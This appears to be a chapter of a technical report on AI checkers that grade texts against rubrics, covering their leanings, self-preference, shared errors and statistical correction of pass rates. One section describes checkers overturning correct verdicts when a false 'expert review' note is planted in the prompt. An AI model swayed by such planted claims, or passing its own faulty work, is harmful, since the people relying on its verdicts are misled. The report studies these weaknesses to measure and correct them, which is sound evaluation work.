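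When checking coding records, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as compulsory or applied a rule in a situation that didn't trigger it. For example, if a project rule requires updating the documentation whenever a public function changes, such a checker might fail an agent for not updating it even when no public function changed.

The same model can be strict on one kind of text and lenient on another. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records but often accepted near-matches in research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient on coding records and strict about facts and formatting in reports. A developer therefore can't assume that a checker's strictness on one task will carry over to another.

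Sometimes the extra demand is in the criterion itself. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) built 12 artificial cloud-computing systems with known security flaws and had three Claude 5.5 models check reports about them. A report passed only if it met every criterion. When a person had written the criteria, 96% to 98% of the correct reports passed, but only 2% to 8% passed when a language model had written criteria for the same systems. The model's criteria included requirements that were not in the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. All three checkers gave similar results, so replacing the checker would have made almost no difference.

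Asgari and colleagues found a milder version of this on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. When asked only whether an answer was faithful, a checker passed 81% of the faithful ones. With ten general yes/no criteria, it passed only 41%. About half of the faithful answers to questions failed a criterion that prohibited any conclusion beyond what the source directly supports. Answering a question from several passages usually takes a little inference, which the annotators had accepted.

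When a checker seems too harsh, it makes sense to read the criteria before changing the model. If the criterion states the demand that seems too harsh, the verdict is correct and the criterion needs rewriting; otherwise, the checker has made a mistake.

### A correct refusal that breaks a rule

One case in RuVerBench involves an assistant with a hidden system prompt. The prompt says never to reveal secrets from a certain configuration file, and never to mention this rule to the user. A user who is fixing a deployment asks the assistant to paste a payment key from the file. The assistant refuses, and explains that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. (Peng and colleagues condensed the case from a real one.)

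One criterion is whether the assistant avoids quoting or paraphrasing the system prompt. The checker answered "yes" because the assistant had not revealed any secrets. The correct answer is "no" because, although the assistant was right to refuse, it told the user about the hidden rule.

The checker seems to have judged whether the assistant behaved well in general, rather than whether it met the criterion. Other cases in the benchmark look similar. One criterion required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English. Another required the agent to read every file before editing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted an edit to a file that the agent had just created and not read, because the agent already had the file's contents. In each case the checker reasoned sensibly but reached the wrong verdict. Such mistakes are most likely when a rule is unusual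 or looks pointless in the situation, and developers often need a checker most for rules like these.

### Long texts

Nearly every checker did worse on RuVerBench's coding records than on its research reports, which average 7,100 tokens and are about a seventh as long. GPT-5.4 scored 2 points lower on the coding records, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 8 points lower, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much smaller model, scored 18 points lower. The internal group of human annotators scored 7 points lower.

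The two kinds of text differ in more than length, so we can't attribute all the errors to length. Studies that vary length more directly suggest that strong models handle long texts well. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) had models choose the better of two responses to tasks with contexts of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 was right about 81% of the time at every length. Kev-4B, a small model that returns a choice with no reasoning, was right 78% of the time at 4,000 tokens, lost about 20 points at 8,000, and fell to 44% at 64,000 (though it could process only nine of the longest cases). *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) compared short and long outputs in six datasets and found no general rule for how length affects accuracy. On one dataset of subjective preferences, some models were more accurate on the longer texts.

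Neither study had models check separate criteria, and this may be where length does most harm. Finding one fact in a long text is fairly easy for a strong model, but many criteria for coding agents apply to every step. Suppose an agent makes 40 edits and must read each file before editing it. If a checker judges each edit correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets through a flawless record without a false alarm is

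0.99^40 ≈ 0.67.

The checker would wrongly fail a third of the flawless records, but only about 5% if they had 5 edits. A longer text is harder here because the checker has more chances to make a mistake. An equally long text with only one relevant passage would not have this problem. For "every" or "never" criteria, a program that first extracts the relevant steps could shorten the checker's task considerably.

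### Why the two benchmarks look so different

GPT-4o scored 56% on RubricEval and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% on RuVerBench, results that suggest opposite conclusions about checkers. GPT-OSS-120B was tested on both, so comparing its two scores is fairer.

| Test | Balanced accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|
| RubricEval, easy set | 89.6% |
| RuVerBench, research reports | 88.9% |
| RuVerBench, coding records | 77.1% |
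| RubricEval, hard set | 75.9% |

This model scores nearly the same on both benchmarks, with just under 90% on the easier part of each and about 76% on the harder part. Most of the gap between the headline figures must therefore come from differences between the models tested. The GPT-4o version in RubricEval dates from November 2024, while Peng and colleagues ran the leading commercial models in April and May 2026.

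RubricEval's responses are mostly short chat replies, and its hard set is difficult because Pan and colleagues picked cases on which other models disagreed. RuVerBench's coding records are difficult because they are long and the evidence is scattered. Peng and colleagues made their test easier in one respect by removing unclear criteria, which a checker would still face in ordinary use.

### Results from newer models

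In later tests, recent models didn't always score highly. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three inexpensive models in September 2026. On HealthBench, GPT-5.6 Luna matched the physicians' majority verdict 70.4% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 76.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 79.6%. On students' chemistry answers, all three scored between 76% and 79%.

Gemini 3.8 Flash did much better on investment banking in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). AI agents had produced spreadsheets, slides and documents for 24 banking tasks. Two bankers judged the results on 2,464 criteria, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached an F1 score of 0.895 for finding unmet criteria, the highest of the eight models tested.

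A likely reason for the gap is that the criteria differ in clarity. The two bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria (a kappa of 0.82), whereas physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of the HealthBench cases. When experts are that divided, a checker can match the majority verdict almost every time only by learning the majority's habits.

The banking test also shows which criteria remain difficult even when the checker can open the files and run code. Dücker and colleagues report these error rates for their own checker, running on Gemini 3 Flash.

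| What the criterion requires | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| Judge fonts, colours, layout and branding | 16.1% |
| Trace a value between sheets or files | 15.4% |
| Apply accounting conventions | 10.9% |
| Check disclosures and the written argument | 10.3% |
| Check titles and labels | 9.0% |
| Recalculate a figure | 7.0% |
| Check the order of dates and periods | 7.0% |
| Confirm that required sections and files exist | 4.9% |
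| Compare a number with its source | 4.8% |

All four checking systems in the study had difficulty tracing values between files, with error rates from 14% to 29%. As with coding rules, the evidence is in several places, and missing one link leads to a wrong answer.

Some errors occur because the checker lacks information about what happened. On a second set of tasks, in which agents managed people's calendars and messages, a system that graded text snapshots of the files before and after the work gave wrong verdicts on 21.8% of the criteria. A checker that ran on the same model but could query the calendar and message applications directly was wrong on 5.3%.

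Changing the model can also replace one kind of error with the other. These rates for the banking criteria are calculated from the error counts that Dücker and colleagues report.

| Model | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | F1 for unmet criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.2% | 86.2% | 89.7% | 0.864 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.5% | 95.5% | 93.0% | 0.892 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 83.7% | 97.3% | 90.5% | 0.849 |

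GPT-6.1-Sol is newer than GPT-5.4 but scores lower, because it rejects about one in six criteria that the bankers considered met. It wrongly passes fewer than 3% of the unmet ones, so it could still be the best of the three for a job where it is especially important to catch faults. *ComplexIF* (2026) found a similar difference in strictness when three checkers graded the same responses from 14 models. The average pass rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6, 64.3% with GPT-OSS-120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. Those responses have no human labels, so we can't tell which checker was most accurate.

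None of these tests covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so a checker may now be able to score higher. Which criteria are difficult may change more slowly than the scores. In both the training study and the banking test, better models made fewer errors but still had trouble with criteria with several conditions and evidence in several places.

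## Leanings and shared errors of checkers

Some wrong verdicts come more from the checker than from the criterion. Many models lean towards one answer, pass their own text more readily than other models' text, or adopt a verdict that appears in the prompt. A second checker can correct a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one.

### The tendency to say yes

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models write comments on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Each model then checked whether the comments, including its own, were valid. Experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid, for example because they criticised code that wasn't in the program.

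Most of the checkers had a TPR above 96% but a TNR below 25%, like the checker in the 100-case example. The problem would again not show up in accuracy, because a program that approved every comment would be right 92.5% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most bad comments, with a true negative rate (TNR) of 53.5%, but it also had the lowest true positive rate (TPR), 83.8%. It was not only stricter but also better at telling good comments from bad ones, since its balanced accuracy was about 69%, compared with about 61% for a checker with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%.

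At least one checker was far too strict with the model Qwen Coder Plus. The experts judged 92.8% of its comments to be valid, while the checkers' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%.

### Models that lean towards no

Other tests show leanings in both directions. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models 14,320 yes/no questions about words such as "probably" and "might". One type of question says that someone will probably be at a party and asks whether they might be there. To measure a model's leaning, Hasan and colleagues subtracted its accuracy when "no" was correct from its accuracy when "yes" was correct. Scores range from +1 for a model that always answers "yes" to −1 for one that always answers "no".

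By this measure, 15 models leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". The two that leaned most strongly were both very small models, Qwen3 0.6B at +0.84 and Gemma 4 E2B at −0.66. Two models from the same company, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, leaned in opposite directions, at +0.10 and −0.25. The questions were logic puzzles, and most of the models had to answer without reasoning first, so the figures are weak evidence of how strongly a model would lean when checking a text. But they do show that not all language models lean towards "yes".

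The wording of a question can also reverse a model's leaning. Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" 24% of the time when asked whether a conclusion was "incorrect" or "invalid", but 85% of the time when asked whether the same conclusion was "not correct" or "not valid". "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement, which is a good reason to avoid it in checklists.

Checkers can be too harsh on real texts as well. In the tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, all three language models gave lower average ratings than people did on six of the seven datasets with mostly graded criteria. The difference was largest on essays by language learners, where people chose one of the two highest levels 36% of the time and no language model did so more than 4.2% of the time. GPT-6.1-Sol was also too strict in the banking test.

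A developer therefore has to measure a checker's leaning on the specific task. Once the developer knows the checker's TPR and TNR, a statistical correction can remove much of the leaning's effect on average scores.

### Passing its own work

Testing whether a checker favours its own work requires knowing which of its outputs fail, so *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses criteria that a program can verify. Some come from IFEval, a collection of writing tasks with rules such as "no commas". Others come from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where each of 5,685 tests becomes a criterion and the checker judges whether the code passes. Twelve models both produced the outputs and checked them.

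The paper then calculates a ratio for each checker:

ratio = share of its own failures that it passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes.

If a checker passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' failures, the ratio is 1.5. A checker that passes the same share of both has a ratio of 1. The table shows the ratios for five of the checkers, with 95% confidence intervals.

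| Checker | Writing rules (IFEval) | Code tests (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48 to 2.53) | 20.15 (16.57 to 24.58) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 (0.81 to 1.85) | 5.97 (4.91 to 7.18) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64 to 1.32) | 1.78 (1.58 to 1.99) |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 (1.11 to 1.48) | 0.83 (0.62 to 1.07) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02 to 1.14) | 1.03 (0.97 to 1.08) |

On the writing rules, 11 of the 12 checkers had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. The evidence is much stronger on code, where most of the checkers clearly favoured themselves.

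GPT-5's ratio of 20 is large partly because its denominator is small. GPT-5 judged 97% of the code tests correctly, so it must have passed very few of the other models' failures. Its own failures may also be harder to spot, since it is a good programmer. To allow for this, the paper sorts the programs into four groups by how often all 12 checkers judged them correctly, and compares programs within each group. In the three harder groups, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15.

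Even so, the code results may not show favouritism. A model that misread a programming problem when writing the code will probably misread it again when checking the code, and so approve its own mistake. Sorting by difficulty doesn't rule this out, because a program can be easy for most checkers to judge and still contain the one misunderstanding that the model that wrote it repeats. The effect on anyone using the scores is the same whether the cause is favouritism or a repeated misreading.

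A majority vote among five checkers from different model families reduced but did not eliminate self-preference on the writing rules, and it did not lower accuracy. The checkers' quality contributed more to this reduction than the variety of families. Removing criteria on which the checkers often disagreed also helped, but having the models reason for longer did not.

No program can determine the correct answers for HealthBench, so the paper compares each checker's scores with scores based on a majority vote of five large models. It also corrects for the average difference between the two, so a checker that scores every model too high doesn't appear to favour itself. After this correction, GPT-5 still scored itself 4 to 5 points too high out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B scored itself almost 11 points too high. Differences this large can change the ranking of the leading models.

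Self-preference probably doesn't explain all of Gemma's 11 points. The same checker gave GPT-5 about 12.5 points too few, and several other small checkers gave Gemma 3 4B between 3 and 5 points too many. An inaccurate checker shrinks the gaps between models, as in the 100-case example, so weak models score too high and strong ones too low. Inaccuracy can't easily explain GPT-5's bonus, because GPT-5 is a strong model.

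Self-preference on HealthBench was stronger for criteria that describe faults, and for those about communication or sending patients to emergency care, than for criteria about following instructions. For ranking models, the safest checker is one from a model family that isn't being ranked.

### A false hint in the prompt

A checker that can run code or query a database should be harder to mislead than one that only reads a text. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this with four checkers on records of AI agents' work. The checkers had tools for inspecting what each agent had done, and separate test programs supplied the right answers. Each checker judged every record three times without a hint, then three more times with a note in the prompt saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

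The false note overturned up to 40% of a checker's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the task. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The checker queried the database, confirmed that all 200 records were there and concluded that the evidence pointed to success. It still failed the agent, explaining that it was deferring to the expert.

Three language models classified the overturned verdicts. They judged that the two Claude models in the test had usually reached the correct conclusion before abandoning it (67% of cases for Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Opus 4.7). The two open models more often stopped investigating too early or invented a reason for the new verdict. The Claude models changed their verdicts more often when they had taken more steps to investigate, perhaps partly because difficult cases take more steps.

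The wording of the note made a large difference. In a related test, Sonnet 4.6 marked which faults a failed attempt contained, and it reported many more when the note claimed that certain faults were present than when the note asked it to look for them. Confident wording and a claim to expertise also strengthened the effect, but even a remark by someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

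On four of the five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did. Accepting the false claims of failure made the checkers reject good work, which shows that accepting what the prompt says is different from the tendency to say "yes".

A line in the prompt telling Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced the share of its correct verdicts that the note overturned, from 18% to 5%. But it also reduced the share of its wrong verdicts that a correct note fixed, from 30% to 12%. Many prompts include the result of an earlier screening, and the simplest precaution is to leave it out.

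### Checkers that return only probabilities

A different kind of model might provide an independent second opinion. A *decision model* reads a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. When asked whether the bridge explanation names the council, it might return 0.90 for "met", 0.07 for "unmet" and 0.03 for "cannot assess". It can check a text against all the criteria in one request.

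Rao and Callison-Burch compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models. The test had 5,003 cases from seven benchmarks, and each case paired a text with a criterion. The table shows each checker's total cost and time, and its accuracy on the two datasets that have only yes/no criteria. The language models' costs and all the times are rounded.

| Checker | Cost | Time | Chemistry answers | HealthBench |
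|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.063 | 29 seconds | 81.0% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.80 | 14 minutes | 77.8% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.20 | 105 minutes | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.50 | 16 minutes | 76.1% | 79.6% |

Rao and Callison-Burch divided the cases into nine datasets, which gives 27 comparisons between Jev and a language model. Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. The Decider, which costs about as much as Jev, was better in eight and worse in five. For routine checking, a decision model can therefore often replace an inexpensive language model at a small fraction of the cost.

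Details that shouldn't matter can change a decision model's verdict. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested this by having eight decision models choose the better of two answers. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. All eight also changed some verdicts when the two answers swapped places, which language models from 2026 hardly did. Answer order can't affect a yes/no criterion, because there is no second answer, but tone still could.

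The same prompts that misled the decision models also tended to mislead the language models. This is not very surprising, because most decision models are language models that their developers retrained to return probabilities. Five of the eight came from the Qwen family.

### Why a second checker adds so little

From each of the seven graded datasets, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 cases where Jev was most confidently wrong. The three language models also judged these 84 cases, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have done so. That baseline is high because it allows for leanings the checkers share, such as rating too low. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

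Some of these errors are debatable. Of Jev's 84 cases, 72 had several human raters, and the raters disagreed in 62 of those. When people are split and all the checkers give the same answer, that answer may be a reasonable position rather than an error. But the checkers also repeated errors in cases where the human raters were unanimous.

Shared errors limit what a *cascade* can achieve. In a cascade, a cheap checker judges every case, keeps the verdicts it is confident about and passes the rest to an expensive checker. The cascade differs from the expensive checker only on the cases that the cheap one keeps:

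gain over the expensive checker = (kept cases that only the cheap checker gets right − kept cases that only the expensive checker gets right) / all cases.

Suppose the cheap checker keeps 600 of 1,000 cases. If it alone is right in 20 of them and the expensive checker alone is right in 15, the cascade is only half a percentage point more accurate than the expensive checker. On each of the graded datasets, Jev alone was right in at most 14 of the cases it kept in the best cascade. When inexpensive language models took the uncertain cases, no cascade that started with Jev beat the best single checker by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch picked the confidence threshold on the test cases.

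Cascades that started with the Decider gained at most 1.7 points, partly because the Decider was already the best single checker on six of the nine datasets. That left little to gain by passing cases to another checker.

Cascades are still a good way to save money. On seven of the nine datasets, a cascade that started with Jev matched the most accurate language model for less than half the cost. On the chemistry answers, it did so for 6.6% of the cost.

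### How many votes a jury really has

A *jury* of several checkers that vote on every case has the same problem. To measure it, researchers mark each verdict as right or wrong and calculate ρ, the average correlation between two checkers' errors. The number of independent checkers that would provide as much information as a jury of n is then

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*SynthAVE* (2026), which presents a method for labelling products in online shops, estimates ρ at 0.36 for 21 combinations of model and prompt. The formula gives 21 / 8.2, or about 2.6 effective votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of checkers would provide less than 1 / 0.36, or 2.8, effective votes. The correlation was 0.53 between checkers from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family adds more than a new prompt. The full jury still did better than any single member.

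Other estimates are similar. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine checkers from seven model families gave between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes when judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, where ten checkers gave about 3.5 effective votes, the correlation ρ was between 0.13 and 0.28 for different subsets of the checkers. It was higher, 0.36 to 0.39, for two copies of a model that differed only in their random training seed.

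Asking the same model repeatedly adds even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, estimated a correlation ρ of 0.944 to 0.972 for repeated answers from Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 model chose the better of two answers 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

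A majority vote is especially unhelpful when a jury's members share a leaning. In the study of student programs, a majority vote of the 14 checkers caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues did better with a "minority veto", which rejected a comment if at least four checkers called it invalid. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. But the checkers must often have missed the same invalid comments, because if each had caught 25% of them independently, the veto would have caught about 48%.

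### Why RuVerBench found so little overlap

One result seems to contradict this. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on RuVerBench and found an average overlap of only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding records. They conclude that errors depend more on the model than on how difficult the criterion is.

However, the studies use different measures. The paper gives no formula for overlap, but it is usually the number of cases both checkers get wrong divided by the number at least one gets wrong. Accurate checkers make few errors, so even a small overlap can be well above chance. The table shows this for checkers that are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases.

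| Errors that two checkers share | Overlap | Errors of one that the other repeats | Correlation | Effective votes of three such checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (chance) | 5% | 10% | 0 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 18% | 30% | 0.22 | 2.1 |
| 60 | 43% | 60% | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The RuVerBench results are close to the middle row. If the three models' errors were independent, their scores would imply an overlap of roughly 4% on reports and 7% on coding records. The observed overlap is about four times as high on reports and three times as high on coding records. This corresponds to a correlation of a little over 0.2, which is within the range Hossain and colleagues found for their open models. These estimates treat each model's balanced error rate as its overall error rate.

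The 96% for Jev's errors can't be compared directly with an overlap between all the errors of two models. It measures how often other checkers repeated a particular wrong answer, and only for the errors that Jev was most confident about, where other checkers are especially likely to agree.

The findings agree that checkers share errors but differ on how much. The three frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested were worth only 1.4 votes (last row), while those tested on RuVerBench were worth about two. One likely reason is that Peng and colleagues removed unclear criteria from RuVerBench and had two groups of people label every case. When labels are more debatable, several checkers can give the same sensible answer and all be marked wrong.

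Another reason is that the RuVerBench models leaned in different directions. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict, while the other two were more lenient. A strict checker typically errs by rejecting a criterion that is met, and a lenient one by accepting a criterion that is unmet, so these two errors can never occur in the same case.

If the three checkers in a jury are like those in the middle row, their majority will be wrong on between 30 and 90 of the 1,000 cases, depending on how often all three are wrong together. That is always fewer than the 100 errors of a single checker. If they are like those in the last row, the majority will be wrong on between 60 and 140 cases, so the jury could do worse than one of its members.

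Comparing which labelled cases each candidate gets wrong, as well as how many, therefore helps in choosing a second checker. A strict checker works well alongside a lenient one if a person reviews the cases on which they disagree. With a second lenient checker and a majority vote, the two lenient checkers would usually outvote the strict one.

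## Measuring and correcting the checker's errors

An audit measures a checker's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) on the kind of text it will judge. These rates can then be used to correct an average score, but any errors in them carry over into the corrected score.

### An audit in four steps

Suppose a checker has a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, as in the 100-case example, and has given 10,000 verdicts, 9,200 "yes" and 800 "no".

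The auditor first draws cases for people to label, including enough unmet ones. In a random sample where a fifth of the criteria are unmet, finding 100 of them takes about 500 labels. Drawing extra cases from the "no" verdicts, where unmet criteria are more common, takes fewer labels but distorts the result unless the auditor corrects for it. Suppose people label 200 "yes" and 200 "no" verdicts, and find about 33 unmet criteria in the first group and 125 in the second. The checker appears to have answered "no" for 125 of the 158 unmet criteria, a TNR of 79%. But "yes" verdicts are 11.5 times as common as "no" verdicts, so each labelled "yes" has to count 11.5 times as much, which lowers the TNR to 25%.

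Next, people label the cases without seeing the checker's verdicts, which could sway them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against using the same cases to improve the checker's prompt. If a developer rewords the prompt until the checker agrees with the human labels, the checker is fitted to those cases, and the audit will understate its errors on others.

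The third step is to calculate TPR and TNR separately for each kind of criterion or subject, because they can differ widely. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged answers to exam questions by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Youden's J (TPR + TNR − 1) was 0.40 and 0.52 for their mathematics answers, but 0.09 and 0.38 for their biology answers. But each TNR estimate needs its own cases where the criterion is unmet. If a checker catches 5 of 20 such cases, its TNR could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%, and halving the width of that range takes about four times as many labels.

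Finally, the audit has to be repeated when the checker or the texts change. A newer or larger checker isn't necessarily better. When Yang and colleagues compared successive sizes or releases in two model families, only 2 of 18 steps up brought a significant gain. A checker can also get worse as the texts get better. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites one in which a checker's TNR fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the answers got stronger, presumably because that model's mistakes became harder to spot.

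### Correcting a pass rate

Let p be the share of criteria that are really met and q the share of "yes" verdicts. A "yes" is either a met criterion that the checker passes or an unmet one that it misses, so

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR).

Collecting the terms that contain p gives q = p × (TPR + TNR − 1) + 1 − TNR, and therefore

p = (q + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

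Suppose the checker answers "yes" to 82% of the criteria in a new batch. With a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, p is 0.07 / 0.21, or about 0.33, so the texts meet only a third of their criteria. The 82% is high because this checker would answer "yes" 75% of the time even if no criterion were met, and 96% of the time if all were. 82% is a third of the way from 75% to 96%.

Because the scale is so compressed, small errors in the audit have large effects. If the TNR is really 0.30 instead of 0.25, p rises from 0.33 to 0.12 / 0.26, or about 0.46. For a checker with a TNR of 0.90, the same 5-point error would raise p only from 0.33 to 0.37.

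The next table shows what happens when an audit finds a TNR of 25% and everything else is known exactly. It shows zero where the formula gives a negative number.

| Unmet cases labelled | 95% interval for the TNR | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11% to 47% | 0% to 67% |
| 100 | 18% to 34% | 0% to 54% |
| 400 | 21% to 29% | 18% to 45% |

In practice, the TPR and q are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues combine all three sources of uncertainty in one confidence interval. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

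[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²,

where n is the number of verdicts, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of unmet and met cases that people labelled. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side of p.

With 1,000 verdicts and 100 labelled cases each of met and unmet, the weak checker's corrected rate is 33%, plus or minus 30 points. Running the checker on a million more texts would narrow the margin only to 28 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 unmet cases. If the checker had a true negative rate (TNR) of 0.90, the same audit would give a margin of 6 points.

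The weak checker is therefore worse than no checker. If people labelled 200 random cases and reported the share they found met, the margin would be between 6 and 7 points. According to Lee and colleagues, a checker with equal TPR and TNR needs more than about 85% on both for the corrected rate to be more precise than using the same number of human labels directly. None of the seven models they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, had error rates low enough for this, though GPT-4.1 mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

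The intervals around the corrected rate appear trustworthy when the correction is worth making. In simulations with a TPR of 0.9, a TNR of 0.7 and 200 labelled cases, they contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did.

### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the same human labels differently. It starts from the human result on a random sample, then adjusts it according to how the checker's verdicts on that sample compare with its verdicts on all the texts:

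estimate = share met in the sample, according to people + λ × (checker's "yes" share on all texts − its "yes" share on the sample).

Say people find that 36% of 200 sampled criteria are met. The checker answers "yes" to 84% of the sample but to only 82% of all the criteria, which suggests that the sampled criteria are met slightly more often than the rest. With λ at 0.3, the estimate is 36 − 0.3 × 2, or 35.4%. A newer version of the method, PPI++, chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the checker's answers reveal little about the human labels, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on those labels, so a weak checker harms the estimate much less than it does in the correction formula.

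Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth:

effective labels = m / [1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N)],

where m is the number of labelled cases, N is the total number of cases, and ρ is the correlation between the checker's verdicts and the human labels. With 200 labels among 10,000 cases and a true pass rate of a third, the checker with a TNR of 0.25 has a ρ² of about 0.07, which makes the 200 labels worth 214. With a TNR of 0.90, ρ² is about 0.69 and they are worth about 620. From his simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a checker below 0.2 not worth using. He also advises labelling at least 30 cases for each system being compared.

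A checker that agrees closely with people may still need correction. In one of Arawjo's simulated cases, a checker had a kappa of 0.81, which many researchers would accept as proof of reliability. Yet a standard statistical test on its raw verdicts found a difference between two equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A checker can be right about most cases and still make errors that slightly favour one system, and with enough verdicts even a small bias becomes statistically significant.

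Each method depends on a different assumption. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the texts it will be applied to. The correction formula can use labels from a batch with a different pass rate, as Lee and colleagues confirm in simulations, but only if the checker's TPR and TNR are the same in both batches. Comparisons between models often violate that condition, because they have to use one set of labelled answers for every model.

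In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but Mistral Large judged Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's. The table shows the estimated difference in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen |
|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction formula, same error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
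| Correction formula, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Correcting with shared error rates made a wrong result much worse, and the interval didn't reveal the problem. Using separate rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ found the right direction but not the right size. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model first and making weaker claims if it is low or differs between models. This is sensible, since no method here gave a good answer.

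*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to cases where earlier human preferences determine which models to compare next.

### The minority veto and the regression

Jain and colleagues tested two other remedies on their student-program data, where most checkers approved nearly everything. They wanted to estimate what share of each model's comments on the programs was valid. Experts had labelled the comments from six models, so the researchers could measure the largest error in these estimates across the six.

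The worst single checker was off by 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote of all 14 was off by up to 14.8, largely because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. Repairing most of these reduced the error to 4.8. The minority veto reduced the error to 2.8, and missing verdicts hardly affected it. However, Jain and colleagues chose its threshold of four "invalid" votes using the same labelled comments, so the veto would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. The veto also can't catch invalid comments that no checker flags, and all 14 checkers missed more than a quarter of the invalid comments.

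The regression uses the equation behind the correction formula. For model i and checker j, the expected share of "valid" verdicts is

q_ij = p_i × TPR_j + (1 − p_i) × (1 − TNR_j).

With 14 models and 14 checkers, this gives 196 observed shares and 42 unknowns: a rate of valid comments for each model, and a TPR and TNR for each checker. A program searches for the values that best fit the observed shares. Without human labels, it tends to find values that treat the checkers' lenient verdicts as correct, and the largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model's comments made the regression about as accurate as the veto. With labels for five models, the largest error on the remaining one was 1.2 points.

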